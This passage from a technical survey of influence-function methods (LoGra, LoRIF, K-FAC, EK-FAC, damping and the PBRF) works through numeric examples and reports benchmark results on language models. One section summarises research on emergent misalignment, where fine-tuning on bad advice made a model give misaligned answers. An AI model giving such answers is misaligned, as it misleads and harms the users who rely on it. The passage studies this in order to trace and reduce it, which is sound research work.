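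LoGra stores the projected gradients and reads them back for each new query. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of text, it scored about 6,500 times as many pairs of queries and training examples per second as EK-FAC, which has to recompute the training gradients. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes.

The two projection matrices can be random, or they can contain the top eigenvectors of K-FAC. The eigenvector version of LoGra is similar to the Arnoldi method but works layer by layer. It did better than the random version on two image classifiers, as measured by LDS and by a test that removes the top-ranked examples and retrains. It did relatively poorly on GPT-2, perhaps because Choe and colleagues used a K-FAC formula designed for plain fully connected networks. They used random matrices for their larger language models.

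Choe and colleagues also offer the best general defence of discarding flat directions. Training gradients are typically small along these directions. When the curvature matrix is the Fisher matrix, the average squared component of a gradient along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue σ. Dividing by the curvature cancels this scaling exactly, so if the query gradient follows the same pattern, every direction contributes equally on average. Adding a damping term λ multiplies each contribution by σ/(σ + λ), which suppresses directions with curvature below λ. Choe and colleagues therefore describe projection as a hard version of the damping that practitioners already accept.

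The running example fits this pattern except for its query. The components of A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0.1, the square roots of the curvatures. If the query gradient were (10, 1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1, 1), all three exact scores would be 1. C's lead therefore comes from a query with an unusually large component in the flattest direction. For a more typical query, losing a flat direction is as bad as losing a sharp one, and a network has far more flat directions than sharp ones. The defence covers directions with curvature well below a sensible λ, but it doesn't justify keeping only 10 directions when thousands have curvature above λ.

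### Simplifying the flat directions instead of dropping them

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses LoGra's projected gradients in two further ways. The first reduces storage by approximating each layer's projected gradient, a small matrix, as the product of one column and one row, or as the sum of a few such products. For a 192-by-768 matrix, one column and one row take 960 numbers instead of 147,456. Li and colleagues found that a larger projection stored this way gave better scores than a smaller one stored more precisely.

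In the second step, LoRIF finds the top r eigenvectors of the curvature matrix, as Arnoldi does, but treats all other directions as having zero curvature and adds damping λ. The inverse then divides by σ + λ along a top direction with eigenvalue σ, and by λ along the rest. LoRIF therefore gives the remaining directions the largest weight, 1/λ, whereas Arnoldi gives them zero weight. With r = 0, LoRIF reduces to the gradient dot product.

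With r = 2 and λ = 0.05 in the running example, LoRIF gives scores of 0.10 for A, 0.95 for B and 2 for C. An exact inverse with the same damping would give 1.67 for C, so the ranking is the same. The approximation is close whenever λ is well above the curvatures it ignores, but it overstates the scores of examples like C when λ is smaller than those curvatures.

Li and colleagues measured LDS on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The times are for 487 queries. The larger LoGra setting uses more projected dimensions than the smaller one. The two LoRIF settings use the same number of projected dimensions, but the larger one stores each gradient more precisely and keeps more eigenvectors.

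| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| LoGra, larger | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, larger | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, smaller | 0.21 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, smaller | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |

The first two rows use projected gradients of the same size, and accounting for curvature raises the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31. Curvature had made almost no difference to finding mislabelled digits, so success on that test is weak evidence that a low-rank method can predict the results of retraining.

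Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining such a model repeatedly is infeasible, so they took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. It rose 0.39% for LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGra, which used more storage. This test checks only the examples at the top of the ranking.

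### Removing flat directions on purpose

Wang and colleagues directly tested the value of low-curvature directions. They trained small fully connected networks on 6,144 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), and used EK-FAC to estimate the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix. They then defined five nested subspaces, which contain the directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. While an iterative solver computed the IHVP, they repeatedly projected its current estimate onto each subspace and calculated the LDS of the resulting scores.

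The LDS dropped substantially when the projection removed low-curvature directions. It also kept rising after the solver had converged along the high-curvature directions, while the low-curvature components were still converging. This happened with both plain LiSSA and ASTRA, which converges faster along low-curvature directions. The low-curvature components of the IHVP therefore carried information about retraining.

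Three features of the experiment limit how far this result extends. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 so that the flat directions would have a visible effect, whereas their main experiments on these datasets used 0.0052. With the larger value, the weight on a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.00001 falls from about 9,100 to 192, so removing it would matter much less. The eigenvectors also come from EK-FAC, so some directions labelled as flat may not be flat. Finally, each lower threshold adds directions as well as lowering the curvature. The experiment has no comparison that removes equally many sharp directions, so the drop in LDS could reflect the number of directions removed, as Choe and colleagues' argument would predict.

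This interpretation also reconciles the experiment with LoGra's better results from top eigenvectors on image classifiers. If a method can keep only a fixed number of directions, the sharpest ones may be a better choice than random mixtures, but adding flatter directions still improves the scores. On GPT-2 small, the LDS likewise rose as the projection grew, both for LoGra and for LoRIF with one column and one row per gradient. EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature but keeps every direction, scored highest.

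The larger LoRIF setting scores 0.05 lower than EK-FAC on LDS, but once the gradients are stored, it answers the same queries about 250 times faster. For someone with many queries and a fixed model, that speed can easily justify the lower score. The case for keeping only 10 or 20 eigenvectors and setting everything else to zero is much weaker. It rests mainly on tests of self-influence, and in two of the three tasks above, a random projection that ignored curvature did slightly better.

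## How do Kronecker-factored approximations reach large language models?

Unlike low-rank methods, which keep only a few directions in parameter space, Kronecker-factored methods keep every direction and save memory by restricting the form of the curvature matrix. They treat each layer separately and describe its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The two main versions are K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) and EK-FAC, which corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues. Both began as tools for faster training, and EK-FAC later made it possible to compute influence scores for large language models.

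### The curvature of one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input activations, a vector a, by a weight matrix W to produce the outputs s = Wa. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The weight in row j and column i carries input i to output j, so its derivative is δⱼaᵢ. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore an outer product:

∇L = δaᵀ.

If the input is (1, 2) and the output gradient is (3, −1), the gradient matrix has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights, but M + P numbers specify its gradient on one example.

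For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix G is the average of g̃g̃ᵀ, where g̃ is the gradient for a label drawn from the model's own predictions. Stacking the columns of δaᵀ into one long vector gives a ⊗ δ. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first factor with that entry times the whole second factor. The layer's block of G is then

E[(a ⊗ δ)(a ⊗ δ)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ],

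where E is the average over training inputs and drawn labels. Nothing has been approximated so far, but the block still has (MP)² entries.

### Two small matrices in place of a large one

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[δδᵀ] = A ⊗ S.

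The factor A (distinct from training example A) describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for its output gradients. The factorization would be exact if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent.

Inverting A ⊗ S takes little compute because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To compute an IHVP, a program reshapes the layer's part of the query gradient into a matrix V with the dimensions of W, then computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

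A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full curvature block has 10¹² entries, but the two Kronecker factors together have only 2 × 10⁶. Using the factors reduces storage from four terabytes to eight megabytes, and inversion from about 10¹⁸ operations to about 2 × 10⁹. An optimiser has to repeat this inversion during training, while an influence computation does it only once.

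Martens and Grosse doubted that the independence assumption would ever hold exactly in a realistic setting. They showed that the approximation error for any pair of weights depends on third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure interactions that means and covariances don't capture. These cumulants are zero for jointly Gaussian variables. In a small digit classifier, K-FAC still reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix.

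The running example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose its three parameters are the weights of a layer with three inputs and one output, and each training example activates only one of the inputs. Averaged over the training set, the squared activations are 10, 1 and 0.1. Examples with larger activations also produce larger output gradients, and the average squared output gradients for the three groups of examples are also 10, 1 and 0.1. The true curvatures are the products, 100, 1 and 0.01. K-FAC uses a single average for the squared output gradients, which is 3.7 if the groups are equally common, and estimates curvatures of 37, 3.7 and 0.37.

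### Correcting the eigenvalues

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each of them. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*. It has three steps:

1. Estimate A and S from training data, as in K-FAC.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of both factors. The Kronecker product of any eigenvector of A with any eigenvector of S is an eigenvector of A ⊗ S, which gives MP directions.
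3. Go through the data again and average the squared component of the layer's gradient along each direction. These averages are the corrected eigenvalues.

K-FAC computes its MP eigenvalues by multiplying each of the M eigenvalues of A by each of the P eigenvalues of S. EK-FAC estimates each of the MP eigenvalues separately, which requires storing one extra number per weight. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, this raises storage from two million numbers to three million.

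In the running example, the eigenvectors of A are the coordinate axes, so EK-FAC recovers the exact curvatures.

| Curvature used | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient dot product) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| K-FAC | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EK-FAC | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

K-FAC captures the half of the variation that comes from the activations but averages out the half from the output gradients, so the three examples tie. Hong found that this kind of eigenvalue mismatch caused most of K-FAC's error in small networks.

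George and colleagues prove that, given K-FAC's eigenvectors, the corrected eigenvalues minimize the Frobenius norm of the error, so EK-FAC is never worse than K-FAC by that measure. They add that this does not guarantee a better inverse-matrix-vector product. The Frobenius norm measures absolute error, so the large eigenvalues dominate it, while the inverse is most sensitive to the small ones.

### Where the damping constant enters

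Damping is simple with EK-FAC. The program expresses the query gradient in the Kronecker eigenvector basis, divides each component by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ, and converts the result back to the original basis. This multiplies the gradient by the exact inverse of the damped EK-FAC matrix.

K-FAC's shortcut of inverting the two factors separately does not survive damping, because A ⊗ S + λI is generally not a Kronecker product. Grosse and Martens (2016) note the problem in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*. A common workaround in optimisation is to damp each factor, for example by adding √λ to every eigenvalue of both. If α is an eigenvalue of A and β an eigenvalue of S, the damped product is

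(α + √λ)(β + √λ) = αβ + √λ(α + β) + λ.

The unwanted middle term can be much larger than λ. In the running example, α is 10, 1 or 0.1 and β is 3.7. With λ = 0.01, damping the factors adds 1.38, 0.48 and 0.39 to the three K-FAC curvatures instead of 0.01 to each. This roughly doubles the curvature along the third axis, from 0.37 to 0.76. Two K-FAC implementations with the same λ can therefore produce quite different scores. Computing the eigenvectors of A and S avoids the problem for K-FAC too, since the program can then add λ to each product αβ.

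### What the factorisation leaves out

Both methods set the curvature between different layers to zero. Hong explains that the discarded terms are large when changes to two layers affect the network's outputs in similar ways. Some theory supports dropping them when a network has many output classes, as language models do, but it covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Martens and Grosse found noticeable interactions between adjacent layers in the inverse and developed a more complex version that keeps them.

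The second restriction is on the eigenvectors, which EK-FAC does not correct. Small errors in their direction matter a great deal when curvatures differ widely. Suppose EK-FAC's third eigenvector in the running example is tilted by one degree towards the first axis, where the curvature is 100. Even if EK-FAC measures the curvature along this tilted direction correctly, it gets 0.01 cos²(1°) + 100 sin²(1°), or about 0.04, which is four times the true value. Example C's score then falls from 10 to about 2.5.

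Layers that use the same weights several times need further assumptions. A convolutional layer, for example, applies one set of weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per position. To make this tractable, Grosse and Martens assumed, among other things, that the statistics are the same across the image.

Transformers have the same difficulty with tokens. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the curvature is 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' gradients are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect real text to fall in between and to vary by direction. Gradients may be nearly independent across tokens in directions related to grammar, but strongly correlated in those related to a document's topic. They therefore estimate A and S, which determine the eigenvectors, as if tokens were independent. They then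 estimate the eigenvalues from the gradient of the whole sequence, so only the eigenvalues account for correlations between tokens.

### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models with published influence scores were image classifiers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

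They covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, embeddings and normalisation layers as fixed, and acknowledged that this probably misses some influence. Because EK-FAC treats the layers separately, each score is the sum of the layers' contributions. On average, influence was spread fairly evenly across the network, which is a reason to distrust methods that save time by using only the last few layers.

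Memory was still a constraint because EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight, which is three for a square layer and 5.25 for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. For the largest model, Grosse and colleagues also split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the interactions between blocks, which halved the storage for the factors. Tests on the 810-million-parameter model suggest that this splitting changes the scores only slightly.

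Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications per layer. But computing the training gradients for the full pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work by scoring many queries in the same pass. They approximated each query's IHVP for a layer as a matrix of rank 32, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and outputs, that takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once. The approximation caused negligible error in the scores. They could still search only a fraction of the corpus, typically at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

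### Comparison with LiSSA and the gradient dot product

Retraining models of this size was infeasible, so Grosse and colleagues compared the scores with the PBRF, which requires only fine-tuning. The smaller tests used two regression datasets and three image datasets, of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For each of ten test examples, they scored 500 random training examples and computed the Pearson correlation between the scores and the changes under the PBRF. They ran a similar test with five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model.

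EK-FAC and LiSSA had similar correlations with the PBRF on every task, and both did better than the gradient dot product. Grosse and colleagues describe EK-FAC's IHVP computation as orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA's when there are several queries, and conclude that EK-FAC reaches similar accuracy in at most a tenth of the time. The timings include fitting the factors.

The top-ranked texts also differed. For a query about how economists measure inflation, Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 training sequences with the 810-million-parameter model. Thirty-six of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained at least one of the key terms "consumer price index", "measure" and "inflation", compared with 10 of the gradient dot product's top 50. The sequence that the gradient dot product ranked first was about damage records for used cars. Shared words are a crude sign of relevance, but the difference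 is large.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC is an adequate substitute for LiSSA, at least up to 810 million parameters. The larger models had no such comparison, and the 52-billion-parameter model also used the extra block approximation. The comparison is weaker evidence that the scores predict what retraining would do, since Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF reflects training. Both EK-FAC and the exact damped inverse of G treat the network as linear in its parameters, so neither can represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together, such as the formation of induction heads (attention circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text).

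### A damping constant for each layer

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's λ to 0.1 times the mean of that layer's corrected eigenvalues, so λ scales with the curvature. If a change in the loss function multiplies every eigenvalue by 1,000, λ grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. A fixed λ would become negligible after such a change.

The rule can still have a strong effect, because a few large eigenvalues can dominate the mean. In the running example, the mean is 33.67 and λ is about 3.4. The scores become 0.097 for example A, 0.23 for B and 0.030 for C, so C falls from first place to last even though EK-FAC's eigenvalues are exact.

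The effect is exaggerated here because the example has only three eigenvalues. A real layer can have millions, most of them close to zero, and these pull the mean down. Klochkov and Liu estimate a trace of about 14,500 across the 11 million parameters of the image classifier ResNet-18. Applied to the whole network at once, the rule would set λ to about 0.00013, whereas they used 5 for LiSSA. Two reasonable-looking choices of damping can therefore differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The trace estimate may be inaccurate, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

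### Software in 2026

EK-FAC is now a standard option in software for attributing the outputs of language models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library of the same name from EleutherAI and compares it with two others, Kronfluence and dattri. On a single machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson and Kronfluence each completed EK-FAC attribution for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and dattri for models of up to 0.77 billion. Bergson handled a model of 72 billion parameters when it did not use curvature. Of the three libraries, only dattri includes iterative solvers, namely conjugate gradient, LiSSA and Arnoldi iteration.

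Bergson also offers K-FAC and several other curvature approximations. Users can combine some of them with random projection or gradient normalisation. Normalisation can divide each gradient by its length or rescale it using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter. The library's documentation, *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, describes an influence score as a gradient similarity search with an approximate Hessian in the middle, and calls length normalisation a heuristic. Because of these options, the phrase "influence functions with EK-FAC" does not fully specify a score unless the reader also knows which layers it covers, how the gradients were scaled and what λ was.

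Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times and averaged the LDS over 50 queries.

| Method | Approach | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this with a few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Uses the final weights only | 0.257 |
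| TrackStar | Uses the final weights and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

A better inverse-Hessian approximation alone is unlikely to close the large gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC, because EK-FAC uses nothing from the training run except its final weights. MAGIC follows one particular run step by step, including the order of the batches, and Bergson's training code can keep that order fixed when it removes examples.

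Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to MAGIC that a user's resources allow. But MAGIC and SOURCE need access to the training run, and developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen have often released only the final weights. Methods like EK-FAC remain the practical choice for questions about the pretraining of such models.

### Fine-tuned models, with and without curvature

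Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models and warned that fine-tuning would be harder to analyse. A fine-tuned model has far more parameters than its small dataset can determine, so its final weights depend heavily on the starting weights and on the optimiser, which influence functions do not model. Two studies from September 2026 applied EK-FAC to fine-tuned models, with mixed results.

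*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. Each condition used 12 retraining runs, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these differences.

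EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity, which ignores curvature and divides the gradient dot product by the lengths of both gradients. Paulo and colleagues therefore used the faster cosine similarity for ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the running example, cosine similarity gives all three training examples the same score, 0.58. It removes the advantage example A gets from its long gradient, but it does not account for C's gradient pointing in a flat direction.

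This result doesn't show that curvature is unimportant in general. Paulo and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and computed gradients only for those. The adapters have far fewer parameters than the full model, and their curvature may vary less. Removing a fifth of the data is also a coarse test, because two rankings can differ on many individual examples and still lead to removing similar groups.

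Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a clearer benefit from EK-FAC but also a more serious problem. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and scored the training examples by their influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used Kronfluence for the MLP layers and estimated the curvature from the full fine-tuning set. Deleting the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Changing the weights by other amounts did not help.

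Replacing the responses in the same examples with abstentions, or with attempts to answer, changed the models' behaviour much more than making the same replacements in random examples. On the 1-billion-parameter model, editing examples chosen with EK-FAC also had larger and longer-lasting effects than editing those chosen by gradient dot product, cosine similarity or TRAK. EK-FAC was therefore useful for choosing which examples to edit, but its influence scores mostly failed to predict the effect of reweighting examples, which is what they are meant to estimate. Luo and colleagues left Kronfluence's other settings at their defaults, so a different damping constant might have given better predictions.

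## What question does a damped influence score answer?

Practitioners add a damping constant λ to make the curvature matrix invertible, but λ also changes what the score estimates. Even an exact solver gives different scores for different values of λ, and often a different ranking. An undamped score estimates how an output would change if one training example were reweighted and the model moved to the new minimum. With damping, the score estimates the change when the model is also penalized for moving away from its current parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

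### How λ reweights the directions

Along an eigenvector uᵢ with eigenvalue σᵢ, the undamped IHVP has the component (uᵢ·q)/σᵢ and the damped one has (uᵢ·q)/(σᵢ + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives

σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ).

Damping multiplies each component of the undamped solution, and the matching term of the score, by σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ). This factor is close to 1 where the curvature σᵢ is far above λ, exactly ½ where it equals λ, and close to σᵢ/λ where it is far below λ.

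In the running example, the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01. With λ = 0.3, the three factors are 0.997, 0.77 and 0.032, so A keeps almost all of its score and C loses 97%. The table gives the exact damped scores, with no solver error.

| λ | A's score | B's score | C's score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | C, B, A |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.999 | 9.09 | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | 0.0997 | 0.769 | 0.323 | B, C, A |
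| 3 | 0.0971 | 0.250 | 0.0332 | B, A, C |
| 100 | 0.0500 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | A, B, C |

As λ rises, C falls below B at λ = 0.1 and below A at λ = 1, and B falls below A at λ = 10. By λ = 100, the original ranking is reversed.

Each crossing lies at the geometric mean of two curvatures. B and C, for instance, cross at √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. This is because each training gradient in the example is the square root of the curvature along it, so every score has the form √σ/(σ + λ). For a fixed λ, the score is largest when σ = λ, so λ determines which level of curvature scores highest in this example. Real training gradients spread over many directions, so their rankings change more gradually as λ changes.

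The effect also depends on the query. With the query gradient (10, 1, 0.1), the undamped scores are all 1, so the damped scores equal the factors. The ranking is then A, B, C at every positive λ, and raising λ changes only the gaps between the scores.

As λ approaches zero, the damped score approaches the classical one. As λ grows, every score shrinks towards zero, but λ times the score approaches the gradient dot product, as Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence*. At λ = 10,000, multiplying the example's scores by λ gives 9.90, 1.00 and 0.10, against gradient dot products of 10, 1 and 0.1. Damped scores therefore form a family with the classical score at one end and, after multiplying by λ, the gradient dot product at the other.

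In a large network, the Gauss-Newton matrix G has millions of zero eigenvalues. Along each corresponding eigenvector uᵢ, the damped IHVP has a component of (uᵢ·q)/λ, which grows without bound as λ approaches zero. For squared error and cross-entropy, this growth does not affect the score of any training example that contributed to G, because that example's gradient has no component along these eigenvectors. The score of an example that did not contribute, for instance because G was computed from a random sample of the data, may keep growing as λ falls and so have no limit at zero.

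Damping also affects how readers should interpret the size of a score. Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 to mean that adding one copy of a sequence to the training set raises the log-probability of the query's completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences together. That may well be right, but damping is probably part of the reason the scores are small, since it shrinks every component. In the running example, a λ of 0.3 reduces C's score from 10 to 0.32.

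### Damping as a penalty on moving the weights

Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula also follows from a change to the training objective. Suppose that training has converged to θ\*, and that the refit after reweighting example z includes a penalty on distance from θ\*:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖².

With ε = 0, the minimiser is still θ\*, because both the training loss and the penalty are smallest there. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating at ε = 0, as for the undamped score, gives the same equation with one extra term:

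H · dθ/dε + g + λ · dθ/dε = 0, and so dθ/dε = −(H + λI)⁻¹g.

The damped Hessian is therefore the exact curvature of this penalised objective.

The example of ten numbers with mean 5 shows how different the two objectives can be. Removing the number 14 moves the mean to 4. If the refit also includes a penalty of ½(θ − 5)², which corresponds to λ = 1, the best θ is 4.53. The damped formula predicts a shift of −(1/10) × 9/(1 + 1) = −0.45, to 4.55. This is close to the penalised refit but far from the ordinary one, and a better solver would not change that.

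The damping penalty resembles weight decay, but it pulls the weights towards their trained values rather than towards zero, and only the influence calculation includes it. Weight decay is part of the training loss, and retraining without an example would keep it, so its curvature belongs in H.

Bae and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early on a quadratic loss acts much like penalising distance from the starting point. The penalised refit therefore resembles removing the example and training from θ\* for a limited number of steps. Several solver settings also act as damping for this reason.

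### Adding a penalty on changed predictions

The penalised objective still assumes that training reached a minimum. Suppose the fit to the ten numbers had stopped early, at θ = 6 instead of 5. Continuing to train without the number 14 would move θ to 4, a shift of −2. Continuing on all ten numbers would move it to 5, so half of that shift comes from the extra training rather than from removing 14.

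To separate the two effects, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with a term that is already at its minimum at the final weights θˢ, whether or not training converged. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

as a function of ε. Here yᵢ(θ) is the network's output on training example i and yᵢˢ is its output at θˢ. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second changes the weight of example z, and the third penalises changes to the weights.

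D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above a tangent. If ℓ(y) is the loss as a function of the output, then

D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

The last term subtracts the slope of the loss at the current output, so reducing the training loss further does not reduce the divergence D. For squared error, the target cancels and D is ½‖y − yˢ‖². If a network predicts 3 when the target is 5, changing the prediction to 4 lowers the loss from 2 to 0.5 but raises D from 0 to 0.5, the same increase as changing the prediction to 2.

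For cross-entropy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the difference between the old and new predicted probability distributions. The labels cancel again. Bae and colleagues describe the first term as a training loss in which the model's own predictions replace the labels. The PBRF therefore penalizes changes to the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones, and it depends only on the label of the reweighted example.

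*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that both penalties are zero at the trained weights and never negative. With ε = 0, θˢ is therefore an exact minimiser, even if training stopped early. The survey presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the classical derivation. The PBRF avoids them by defining a different quantity, so it does not support the claim that the score predicts retraining.

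### Why the damped Gauss-Newton score is the derivative of the PBRF

The gradient of one example's divergence with respect to the parameters is Jᵀe, where J is the Jacobian and e = ∇ℓ(y) − ∇ℓ(yˢ) is the change in the slope of the loss. Differentiating again gives

JᵀH_yJ + Σₖ eₖ∇²yₖ.

At θˢ, the outputs have not changed, so e is zero and the second term vanishes. The remaining term, averaged over the training set, is G. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that G is the exact Hessian of the divergence term at θˢ and that the derivation discards nothing. In the Hessian of the ordinary training loss, the corresponding second term is R, which generally does not vanish because the model's predictions are imperfect.

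Adding the curvature of the weight penalty gives G + λI. The same differentiation as before then yields

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹g.

The damped Gauss-Newton score linearises the PBRF at ε = 0. It gives the exact rate of change there, so Dixon and colleagues call it the exact influence for the PBRF. But removing an example requires ε = −1/n, where the formula is a linear extrapolation. Choi and colleagues also caution that the argument is local and doesn't guarantee that the PBRF has a unique minimiser for a change of that size.

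### Five differences between the score and retraining

Bae and colleagues divide the mismatch between an influence score and retraining into five parts, and the fit that stopped at 6 illustrates all of them. The table starts with retraining from scratch without the number 14 and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the damped score with λ = 1.

| Procedure | Fitted value | Change from row above | Name |
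|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 4.00 | | |
| Retrain from the present value, 6 | 4.00 | 0 | Warm-start gap |
| Add the penalty on distance from 6 | 5.05 | 1.05 | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with the divergence | 5.58 | 0.53 | Non-convergence gap |
| Extrapolate linearly from ε = 0 | 5.60 | 0.02 | Linearisation error |
| Solve the linear equation | 5.60 | 0 | Solver error |

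The first part is zero here because the loss has a single minimum, which retraining reaches from any starting point. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because they are differences between answers to different questions. They use "errors" only for the last two parts, which make up the difference between the score and the PBRF it is supposed to approximate.

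They measured the five parts on logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons, an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), four convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer. They set λ to 0.01 for the transformer and 0.001 for the other models. For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. When they retrained from scratch, they reused the initial weights and kept the original batch order for the length of the original run. The procedures that started from the trained weights made half as many passes over the data as the original training. They computed the final scores using LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

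The table shows some of the results, measured as the average distance between the outputs of successive procedures on the training data. The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model and dataset | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, diabetes records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
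| Multilayer perceptron, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The combined gaps are far larger than the errors for every deep network in the table. The proximity gap, which comes from damping, varies the most. It is about as large as the other gaps for ResNet-20 but smaller than the solver error for AlexNet, so the same λ of 0.001 can constrain one network strongly and another hardly at all. The transformer, the only language model tested, has by far the largest linearisation error.

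Linearisation errors are small partly because each test removes only one example out of thousands. When Bae and colleagues removed larger fractions of the training data in a separate experiment, the linearisation error rose sharply.

They also compared the predicted change in test loss with the change each procedure produced. The table gives Pearson correlations for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits, and the last column gives the Spearman correlation with the PBRF.

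| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

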